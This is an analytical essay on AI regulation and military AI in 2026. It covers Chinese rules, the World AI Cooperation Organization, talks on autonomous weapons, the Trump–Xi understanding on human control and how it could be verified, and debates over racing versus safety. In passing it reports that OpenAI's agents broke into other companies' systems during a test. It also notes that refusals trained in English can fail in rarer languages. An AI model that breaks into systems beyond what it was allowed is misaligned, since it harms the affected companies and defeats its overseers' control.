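The assessment follows requirements that China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. They cover 31 kinds of risk, many of them political. A company must keep at least 2,000 test questions and draw 1,000 of them for a test, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample that it ought to answer. The 5% limit keeps developers from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject.

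These tests mostly concern what users may read, and would not show how well Alder can break into a power station. China's Cyberspace Administration does offer guidance on such dangers in its AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction, but companies have no legal duty to follow it.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can therefore train a dangerous model, or run it internally, without undergoing the assessment. The stricter draft of April 2023 would have made developers responsible for the truth and accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large model can guarantee. After companies and academics objected, the final text required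 only effective steps to improve the data's quality, and it added promises to support innovation.

Seven agencies issued the measures, including those responsible for internet content, industry, economic planning and policing. None was a military body, although the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also oversees the office that manages the defence industry. The armed forces have a separate exemption under China's Cybersecurity Law, which leaves the rules for protecting military networks to their command body, the Central Military Commission.

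China has made little progress on a general AI law. The State Council listed a draft in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan without fully explaining why. In August 2025 it issued an "AI Plus" policy, under which intelligent devices and agents are to reach 70% of their potential use by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Legislators also added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article, in force since January 2026, provides for research support and better monitoring of risks. The emphasis on adoption suggests an economic reason for delaying the general law, and Chinese leaders have not publicly linked the delay to the military.

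### What is known about the Chinese military

Chinese leaders are open about their general aim of developing AI for warfare. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government wrote that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. Official texts contain much less information about which systems the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has, how well they work, or how far soldiers control them.

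Foreign researchers therefore rely on patents, academic papers and contract notices. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the PLA published for 2023 and 2024. State defence companies and their institutes won the most, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 organisations with more than one contract came from outside the traditional defence industry. This dataset is better evidence of military-civil fusion than the 2017 plan because it records actual purchases. However, it omits secret contracts, which probably include the most important ones, and an award does not show that the buyer received a working product.

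In October 2025 Reuters reported on PLA tenders and research that involved DeepSeek's models, and on a military vehicle from the state company Norinco that uses one. Researchers in Xi'an claimed that their system, also built on DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield situations in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for planners. The researchers were describing their own work, and the system's speed doesn't show that its assessments were good. Reuters could not establish whether manufacturers had built all the products it found.

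Chinese diplomats have meanwhile argued for restraint. The government's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) called for human oversight of military AI, respect for international law and measures against an arms race. But Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling* (2024) reported that China declined in September 2024 to endorse the REAIM document on keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Two months later, Xi affirmed the same principle with Biden.

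Chinese scholars also present their country's choices as a response to American ones. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of Trump's June memorandum, predicts that if one country speeds up its military use of AI, others will be pushed to catch up. It adds that governments know little about each other's systems and have no reliable channels for reporting AI accidents. This is the security dilemma Jervis described. The argument is also convenient for Beijing because it presents China's military AI as a reaction, although the PLA was pursuing intelligent warfare years before Trump signed the memorandum.

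### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's largest diplomatic project in this field deals only with civilian AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes "beneficial, safe and fair" AI development. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents it as a response to developing countries that want a share of the technology.

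The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) reviewed the agreement article by article. The organisation is to train people, encourage open-source work, align national strategies and technical standards, and match members that need AI with members that supply it. Addressing risks is one of its four purposes. Article 3 limits its work to the civilian domain. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting a developer or testing a model before release.

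Members will decide by consensus if they can and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two-thirds of all members must be present for a quorum. If all 38 countries that had signed by November joined, 26 would make a quorum and 18 votes could pass a decision. But the agreement needs only three ratifications to take effect, and with three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras warns that one vote might then be enough, though that could happen only if the other member present abstained. The organisation may accept money from companies if its members approve, so an AI developer could help pay for a body that aligns AI standards.

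In November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026). *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, from the Russian business site Клерк.ру, gives 26 November as both the date the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian government's resolution accepting it, so the site may have confused the two.

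The founders include Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia, and most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America. Magliveras believes that China never cared much about attracting Western states and wants to set norms for everyone else. Tanner and colleagues also think China is trying to build an alternative set of institutions. The members may have simpler motives, such as getting cheaper models and training. Kazakhstan joined the American-led Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed China's agreement three weeks later, which suggests it wanted the benefits of both.

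### Where military demand shaped the rules

Suppose that Alder's developer operated under each of the three systems in December 2026.

| Situation | EU | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| It offers Alder to the public | Documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk assessment and incident reports | No duties specific to frontier AI | Security assessment and filing, mainly about content |
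| It only does research with Alder | Few duties before release | No duties specific to frontier AI | Outside the Interim Measures |
| It supplies a version to the army alone | The AI Act does not cover the system | The Ministry of Defence's own directive | Rules are not public |
| Officials want to stop public sales on safety grounds | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | They can only ask | They can withhold registration or suspend the service |

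Military and security officials shaped the EU's rules most visibly through the exemption in the original Act, as the minutes of the ambassadors' meetings show. No similar record links defence to the Omnibus, which postponed duties that had never applied to armed forces. According to available reports, Britain put off its bill because of investment, copyright and relations with Trump. Security concerns did influence ministers' decision to turn to cyber defences instead, but those concerns were about attacks on hospitals and government departments, not what British forces wanted to buy.

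China's binding rules reflect the Communist Party's concern with political control and its wish for rapid adoption. They do not cover the army's work, and nothing in the published texts shows that generals asked for the gaps that also benefit civilian laboratories. This lack of evidence is less conclusive than it would be in the EU or Britain, because Xi heads the party, the state and the Central Military Commission and can settle a conflict between them without leaving a record that journalists could find.

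## 2026: the New Delhi, A Coruña, Geneva and Shenzhen meetings

Diplomats kept civilian and military AI apart in 2026, as they had since 2023. The table lists the year's main meetings in order.

| Meeting | Result | Who supported it | Military use | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM summit, A Coruña, February | 20 principles | 35 of 85 attending countries, without the United States or China | The whole subject | None |
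| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February | A declaration, and separate promises by companies | 86 countries and two organisations, including the United States and China | Not a topic | None |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July | A discussion | Open to all 193 UN members | Outside the mandate | None |
| Expert group on autonomous weapons, Geneva, September | An agreed description of these weapons | 128 countries, by consensus | The whole subject | None by itself |
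| Review conference of the weapons convention, Geneva, November | A mandate to work out rules by 2028 | 128 countries, by consensus | The whole subject | Left open |
| Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen, November | An understanding on human involvement | The United States and China | Covered in the American account | None claimed |

### A Coruña

The third REAIM summit on military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, five months later than planned. On 5 February, 35 of the 85 countries attending signed a set of 20 principles, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The signatories included Britain, Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine.

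The signatories affirmed that humans are responsible for weapons that use AI. They encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for operators. They agreed to share information about how they oversee military AI, but only "where consistent with national security", so a government can withhold anything it considers sensitive.

About 60 governments had supported each of the two earlier REAIM texts. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even without legal force. The greater detail therefore probably deterred some governments from signing. But the Seoul text of 2024 was already more practical than the one from The Hague, and about as many governments supported it, although it lost China's support. Delegates in A Coruña also said that tension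 between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign any joint agreement.

The text's level of detail does not explain the American refusal well, because the United States had recently rejected a much vaguer one. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to adopt a resolution on military AI, sponsored by the Netherlands and South Korea, whose main practical step was to arrange three days of informal talks. The United States, which had supported a similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

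In its explanation of the vote, the United States said it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, quotes another part of the statement, in which American diplomats defended both the industry and the armed forces by warning of centralised control over "a critical technology and the United States of America's warfighters". Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, links the vote both to Trump's aim of global dominance in AI and to technology companies' complaints about international controls.

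Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, told Reuters that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves more than their adversaries did. This corresponds to the case in the two-state arms race example where a state gains a military benefit if it races and the other does not.

That explanation works only if signing weakens a country's military relative to its rivals. A rule that an officer must approve every shot would do that, because it would make an army fire more slowly. The A Coruña principles, as Reuters described them, contain no such rule, and testing weapons and training crews usually makes an army more effective. A defence ministry might still refuse to sign because it fears that a stricter text would follow. Brekelmans himself argued that the speed of Russia and China made both AI development and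 work on responsible use more urgent, and his government signed.

### New Delhi

From 16 to 21 February, India hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. Its seven working groups covered subjects such as economic growth, science, skills, and safe and trusted AI, but none dealt with military use. More than 20 heads of state or government attended, along with the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

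The final declaration was the first in the series since Bletchley that the United States, China and Britain all supported. Governments called for secure and trustworthy AI and endorsed several voluntary projects, such as shared collections of tools and examples. They did not promise to test frontier models and did not return to the thresholds for severe risk that ministers in Seoul had hoped to develop.

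Companies made the only new promises specific to frontier AI. A group of foreign and Indian developers, including India's Sarvam AI, promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their models and to improve testing in more languages. The second promise has some value for safety, because a model trained to refuse a dangerous request in English may answer it in a language that was rare in its training data. But neither promise covers what a company should do if a model is too dangerous, which was the central subject of the Seoul commitments.

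Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in New Delhi that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration created no such governance, so he could support it without contradicting himself. Earlier that month, the United States had declined to support the second International AI Safety Report.

The two February texts are a better test of whether specific content deters signatories than a comparison with 2024, because the same governments were in office for both. Neither text was binding, but more than twice as many countries signed the general one as the specific one. The subject may also have mattered, because some governments that will sign a statement about AI and development avoid any statement about weapons.

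### The UN Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Tanner and colleagues call it the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 UN member states, companies, researchers and civil society. The General Assembly had asked it to discuss cooperation and share good practice, and limited it to non-military AI. It cannot negotiate rules, and its mandate provides for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

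The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries that lack computers, skills and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments therefore gave frontier safety a lower priority for reasons unrelated to their armed forces. A country with no large data centre has more to gain from access to models than from rules for the few companies that build them.

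The session also received the first report of a 40-member scientific panel, co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. According to the panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. It found that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lagged behind. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

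The United States had opposed even this panel. The General Assembly agreed its terms without a vote in August 2025, but when it voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and the United States and Paraguay voted against, AP (2026) reported. At the July session, a White House science adviser represented the United States and spoke about adoption and economic growth. The European Commission's representative warned of a race to the bottom.

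The disagreement continued at the Security Council in September. According to the Russian technology site CNews (2026), the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for restrictions and close cooperation. In November, a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution on sharing AI technology and preventing monopolies by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Russia and its co-sponsors had expressly excluded military use from the resolution. Western governments objected mainly to the passages on technology transfer and development.

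The UN held separate talks on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June, which the United States had voted against. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first gathering under UN auspices to cover military AI as a whole, rather than only autonomous weapons. Participants exchanged views but had no mandate to negotiate.

### Autonomous weapons

The expert group on autonomous weapons had until the end of 2026 to propose "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, kept a draft that delegates revised at each meeting. Many governments favoured banning weapons that nobody can use without breaking the law of war and placing limits on the rest. Bruun and colleagues describe three disputes over wording that could each change how many weapons the rules would cover.

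One disagreement was over whether to keep the word "lethal" in the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep it. Most others wanted to remove it, because a manufacturer might claim that a weapon designed to destroy radar stations was not lethal, even if it killed the people inside them.

Governments also disagreed about what a weapon must do by itself to count as autonomous. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that it identify possible targets, select one and attack it. Suppose a computer at headquarters marks every vehicle in a valley as a possible target and sends the list to a drone, which chooses one and fires. Under the three-part definition, the drone's owner could argue that the drone is not autonomous because another machine identified the targets. Britain, New Zealand and others considered identification part of selection, which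 would rule out that argument.

The third dispute was over the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Most governments accepted it. Austria and Pakistan held that the law of war already requires such control, while the United States called it useful guidance for obeying the law. If Austria and Pakistan are right, using a weapon without such control is already illegal, whereas on the American view an army may look for other ways to comply.

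On 5 September 2026 the group agreed on a text. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report, calls the text's definition of these weapons a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to Citizen Digital's article of the same title.

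The convention's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their review conference, which could decide what to do with the text. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked them for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on such a treaty, to finish within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, a Khaama Press article that relies on Reuters.

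Diplomats told the press that Russian objections to the rules of procedure had already forced several formal meetings to be cancelled. The conference ended before dawn on Saturday, after hours of argument over a few words. Delegates agreed "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may have no legal force, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. They set 2028 as the target.

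The proposed treaty negotiations collapsed, as headlines reported, but the conference did produce a new mandate to work out an instrument, where the old one was only to formulate its elements. Julien Thoeni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, called this a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told reporters the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse", according to the Greek account by InfoCom (2026). Human Rights Watch accused governments of putting off the problem, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

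Military interest is a more direct explanation for US opposition here than at the civilian summits, because a treaty would have limited the weapons themselves. The United States opposed binding rules seven weeks after Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. But it was also generally hostile to international rules on AI, so the outcome does not show how much the Pentagon's wishes mattered.

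Some observers and former officers want governments to prepare for a process outside the convention. One possible forum is the General Assembly, where no single country can block a decision and support has been large and fairly steady. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) puts that year's disarmament committee vote on autonomous weapons at 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions. The group counted 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, in November 2025, and its *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a rise to 163 in favour in October 2026. China abstained when the full Assembly voted in December 2025. The main military powers could still decline to join a treaty from that forum, as they did with the landmine treaty.

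### Shenzhen

On 19 November, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing, Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He used the term "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI".

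Bessent gave two versions of the agreement. The first was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and the second was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The second is much narrower, since armies make thousands of decisions after launching an operation.

China's account is more general still. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The quotation does not mention military decisions, and it describes Xi's proposal, not an agreement between the two men. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

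The following cases, one of them involving the imaginary model Alder, show how much depends on the wording.

| Case | Human involved in any military decision | Human involved in launching a major operation | AI under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software proposes a target and an officer approves it after ten seconds | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| An officer sends out drones that choose their own targets for an hour | Forbidden if each target is a decision | Allowed | Depends on whether the officer can recall them |
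| A ship's guns fire automatically at incoming missiles | Forbidden if read strictly | Allowed | Allowed if the crew can switch them off |
| An officer orders Alder to disable a port's computers, and it chooses how | Forbidden if each step is a decision | Allowed | Unclear |
| A system launches a large missile strike after a false alarm, without asking anyone | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

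The last case is the only one that all three versions clearly rule out, so two governments could each claim to be keeping the promise while fielding very different weapons. Another weakness is that an officer who approves every suggestion within seconds, as in the first case, is involved but exercises little judgement.

Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of force but is less precise. In December 2025 the United States, Britain and France voted against a General Assembly resolution demanding "human control and oversight" of nuclear command and communications systems, although all three had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear use. The resolution, which passed by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions, went further than their promise because it also covered the networks that carry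 warnings and orders. The United States evidently accepts the principle more readily in bilateral talks than in a UN text.

Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

Two months before the understanding, the United States had announced more practical measures following an earlier Trump–Xi summit. Axios and Reuters reported that the 25 September announcement included a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which Beijing called the China–U.S. AI Dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. An incident channel could be useful even without an agreement about weapons. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company during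 a test, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack, though Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe it.

### What verification would require

Arms-control inspectors have traditionally counted objects such as missiles, launchers and bombers. They could count drones too, but they could not tell from the count whether a person approves each attack. A change to a drone's software, or even to one setting, can remove the need for an operator's permission from one day to the next.

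If a drone keeps choosing and attacking targets after jamming has cut its radio link, no operator is approving its shots. A swarm that reacts within milliseconds is also acting without human approval. Outside observers can see these signs only in combat or in exercises they are able to watch, and a slow response does not prove that a person made the decision.

To check compliance reliably, the two governments would need at least the following:

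- a shared definition of a major operation and of human involvement, with examples such as those in the table;
- a list of the systems that the promise covers;
- records showing who approved an attack, when, and what information that person had;
- a way to confirm that the software inspectors examine is the software in the weapon;
- an agreed procedure for disputed incidents, and some consequence for cheating.

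Cryptography could help with the records. After each exercise or operation, an army would compute a hash of its log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the file. It would give the other side the code but keep the log secret. If a dispute arose, it could hand over the log, and the other side could check that nobody had edited it since. The check could not show that the log was true when the army wrote it, or that the officer who pressed the button understood the machine's recommendation.

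Software inspection is harder to accept. An expert who can read a weapon's targeting code may learn how to deceive the weapon, by painting a truck a certain way or sending a false signal. Neither the Pentagon nor the PLA is likely to give a rival that knowledge. Even a thorough inspection would be out of date after the next software update, which in a war may come within days.

In the two-state example with a penalty of 4 for a cheat who is caught, restraint could not hold if the chance of detection was below 25%. Nobody has published an estimate of the real chance of detecting hidden changes to military software, but it is probably low without inspections, and neither president has announced a penalty. The promise therefore depends mainly on each side's interest in keeping control of its weapons. That interest is considerable for a nuclear launch or a large missile strike, where a machine's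 mistake could start a war neither side wants. It is weaker for a drone over a battlefield, where waiting for a person to decide may mean losing the drone.

Governments could begin with steps that do not require access to code. Bruun and colleagues describe a 2025 report on military AI in which Guterres encouraged governments to consider transparency and confidence-building measures. The United States already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, while China has published no comparable rules for the PLA. If they exchanged such rules, each side could see what the other means by human involvement. The Senate committee's defence bill would require targeting records, which would benefit Congress first, but a future agreement with China would need something similar.

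## Does military interest explain why commitments weaken?

Writers who argue about whether military interest weakened the safety commitments often mean different things by "military interest". A defence ministry may oppose limits on AI because it is a customer, but it may also ask for limits to protect the country from other people's weapons.

### Five possible causes

| Proposed cause | How it would weaken a commitment | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
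|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption at drafting | Negotiators leave out the uses that could do the most harm | Drafts or minutes in which defence officials demand the exemption | The parts that weaken later are the civilian ones |
| Fear of a rival's gain | Officials drop a limit because an adversary might not observe it | They restore the limit once the rival accepts it too | They also drop rules that cost hardly any time |
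| The buyer's power over developers | A ministry makes sales depend on removing a limit | A company gives way after the ministry demands it | Companies give way before any demand, or refuse |
| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot check whether anyone keeps the promise | Officials classify results they used to publish | The results were never public |
| Transfer of testing | Security agencies test only for the dangers that concern them | Other tests stop after the transfer | Other tests continue, and officials act on bad results |

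The minutes of the EU ambassadors' meetings confirm that governments fought for the military exemption in the AI Act. But the exemption cannot explain why the EU later postponed the Act's duties on hiring software and medical devices, which it did not cover. It might even protect the rest of the Act, since a ministry that is already exempt has less reason to fight it.

The evidence on the Pentagon's power as a buyer is mixed. The prospect of sales may have attracted OpenAI, Meta and Google when they loosened their bans on military use, but there is no sign that anyone threatened them. The clearest example of a buyer getting its way is Anthropic, which gave up most of its restrictions when the Pentagon told it to but refused to drop the last two. The Seoul promises on testing and stopping were not part of the bargaining.

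### Abiri's "Regulation Sacrifice"

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives the fullest account of how fear of a rival weakens rules. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a state should put off safety rules until it has won the AI race. His title plays on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, because if every state puts off safety rules, none gains a lasting advantage and all are less safe.

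He argues that the belief makes sense only if three assumptions hold. A lead gained by moving fast must last. Safety rules must cause enough delay to matter in the race. The security gained by arriving first must outweigh the new dangers of releasing models with little oversight.

Most of Abiri's figures concern the first assumption. In January 2024 the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.3% on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. By February 2025 the lead had fallen to 1.7%. On a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, even though private investors put $109 billion into American AI that year and $9.3 billion into Chinese AI. Abiri attributes this to knowledge spreading through open publication, leaks and researchers who change jobs, and to the same performance getting cheaper.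 The price of running a model at a fixed level of ability fell about 280-fold in the two years to October 2024.

Votes on chatbot answers are weak evidence of which country's models are better at breaking into networks, and the figures are old. Anthropic later estimated its own lead at six to twelve months. That still fits Abiri's view that leads last for months, but a few months may be enough for some military purposes. An intelligence service with the better model could find ways into a rival's networks and keep using them after the rival had caught up. Abiri accepts that the sacrifice could be rational if a short lead brought decisive benefits of this kind.

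On the second assumption, he argues that clear rules often help an industry, and credits environmental standards with the rise of the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is loose, because a carmaker that meets the standards can sell to buyers who want cleaner cars, while an AI developer that waits a month for a test only loses time. The stronger point is that a month is short compared with a rival's half-year lag, so a government that refuses even a compulsory 30-day review is unlikely to be acting only from fear of that rival.

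Abiri mainly tries to show that the Regulation Sacrifice is a mistake, which does not settle whether it had any effect, since officials can act on a false belief. He writes that national security and "not only commercial interests" lie at the heart of the race argument, yet most of the Americans he quotes are company executives and politicians. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could hurt both competitiveness and national security. Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on frontier models, also on security grounds. Anthropic wanted fewer barriers to deployment, but also wanted the government to be able to assess powerful models quickly. In 2018, long before anyone regulated frontier AI, Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies.

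The fear of China is more than a lobbying argument, however. American chip controls have hurt American companies, and Abiri cites one round that cost Nvidia $8 billion of sales in a single quarter. Officials who only wanted to please the industry would not have imposed them. So the fear is real enough to override commercial interests on exports, where the controls slow China. It is a weaker explanation for dropping safety tests at home, because companies' interests and the fear of China both favor dropping them, so their effects are hard to separate.

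He sees a similar pattern in Beijing but admits the evidence there is more circumstantial, because officials deliberate in private. One of his examples is the softening of the 2023 chatbot rules. Companies had asked for those changes, so growth policy explains them at least as well as military interest does.

### Would a lead make AI safer?

Other writers reply that a democratic lead protects safety. The American commission on AI and national security, which reported in 2021, wanted the United States to stay well ahead of China partly so that democracies would set the terms on which the world uses AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the first country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to gain a decisive military advantage. He argued that a lead of a year or two would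 give the United States time to solve safety problems, while a lead of a month or two would force it to rush.

The reasoning is sound but incomplete. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when everyone's capability is known, the winner takes more care the further ahead it is. Under Anthropic's safety policy since February 2026, the company would likewise not pause without a significant lead. But a lead improves safety only if the leader gives up some of it to be more cautious, and a government that treats the lead itself as the goal always has a reason not to. The AI Action Plan's aim of global dominance sets no point at which the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down.

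Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang doubted that rivals would allow such a lead. Schmidt had chaired the 2021 commission, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a Pentagon contractor. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they argued that other states would feel threatened enough by a state close to superintelligence to sabotage its project, first by spying and cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. They called the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and thought governments could stabilise it by making the threats clear and keeping dangerous models and chips away from terrorists.

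The disagreement with Aschenbrenner is over whether a rival would wait or attack. Racing ahead may buy time for safety if the rival would wait, but it is dangerous if the rival would attack, in which case armed forces could enforce restraint without a treaty. This kind of deterrence requires a state to see what its rival is building and recognise when it has gone too far, but a rival that fears sabotage has a strong reason to hide its work. Deterrence also does not address accidents with models well short of superintelligence, which most of the promises since 2023 concern. No government is known to have announced such a policy, so it cannot yet explain why any commitment has weakened.

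### How safe is safe enough?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the damage is instead to the standards engineers use to judge whether a system is fit for use. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies.

They start from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the American atomic bomb and later helped to found risk analysis. Starr wanted engineers to estimate the risk and democratic institutions to decide how much was acceptable. For nuclear power he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risks that people already accept. A society's risk tolerance is the amount of risk it will put up with, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody has to act.

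Engineers can turn such a limit into requirements for a particular machine. One common scale has four safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a protective device may fail up to 10% of the times it is needed, and at the highest, no more than 0.01%. If soldiers pressed a drone's emergency stop 10,000 times, the lowest level would allow up to 1,000 failures and the highest only one.

No legislature or regulator has set comparable figures for frontier models. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, developers and AI safety organisations have relied instead on tests of general capabilities and promises to avoid undefined events such as a "large-scale catastrophe", which they call "safety revisionism". An aviation authority certifies each aircraft design against requirements for that type, and they think a model for selecting targets should likewise be tested against requirements for that task,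 because a good score on general puzzles cannot show that it is fit for the job. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima, which was supposed to work out how to evaluate such models for defence, took the same general approach as the developers and was then replaced by an office for rapid experimentation. Khlaaf and Myers West make the same complaint about Britain's AI Security Institute, so a return to the methods of the Bletchley summit would not satisfy them.

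In their account, the armed forces are as much harmed by the lower standards as responsible for them. They argue that commercial models give an enemy new ways into military systems, and they quote the US Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend such models for operational use. They mostly blame technology companies and safety advocates who use a supposed arms race with China, and speculation about human extinction, to justify rapid adoption. On this view, a defence ministry that understood its own interest would insist on stricter thresholds than a civilian buyer.

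They dismissed many fears about what models might do as speculative, but a year later OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, which weakens that part of their argument. General capability tests evidently measure something real, but they do not show how often a model will make a mistake in a particular military job, so the demand for tests in context still holds.

Defenders of military AI answer that a machine need only do better than a tired and frightened soldier. Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason for caution, especially as one software error can recur in every copy of a weapon. But a commander choosing between a machine and a soldier will want to know which kills fewer civilians, which a fixed threshold does not measure.

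The paper documents vague methods and hurried programmes, but no case in which officials lowered a stated military threshold to compete with China, which leaves a gap in its evidence about causes. Such a case is hard to find when thresholds are vague. The Pentagon's threshold for autonomous weapons is "acceptable levels" of failure, and nobody can prove that this has become less strict. The Pentagon's later proposal to cut its operational testing office by two-thirds is closer to direct evidence, though Congress had not settled the budget.

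They also warn that corporate and military secrecy reinforce each other, because companies hide how they build a model and armed forces classify how they use it. The American record only partly supports this, because the testing agreements with developers did not provide for public transparency even before the NSA took over classified cyber tests. British testers still publish some results, although they work with the defence ministry's laboratory.

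### The opposite thesis

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that "profound national security concerns" had led governments to make the rules, above all the fear that models would help malicious people make cyber or biological weapons. Biden's reporting rule, which rested on a defence law, supports this view, as does the survival of the American testing centre under Trump.

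Belfield expected the rules to grow from there:

- companies that had to announce a large training run would later need approval for it;
- companies that had to describe their defences against theft would have to meet a fixed standard;
- owners of large data centres would face audits as well as reporting duties;
- regulators would use independent tests to decide whether a developer could release a model.

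Governments could enforce this by denying advanced chips to companies that refused. Four months later, Trump revoked the order that the American part of the scheme depended on. The forecast was more accurate for Europe, where the Commission can now test a model and restrict its sale, but security fears only partly explain these rules. The European Parliament had insisted on them despite French resistance.

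His account of the origins can be right even though the forecast failed. It is also compatible with the view that armed forces resist limits, since Trump's two June documents pursued both aims. Security arguments tend to produce rules about the dangers that worry security officials. The NSA's tests, for example, cover only cyber capabilities.

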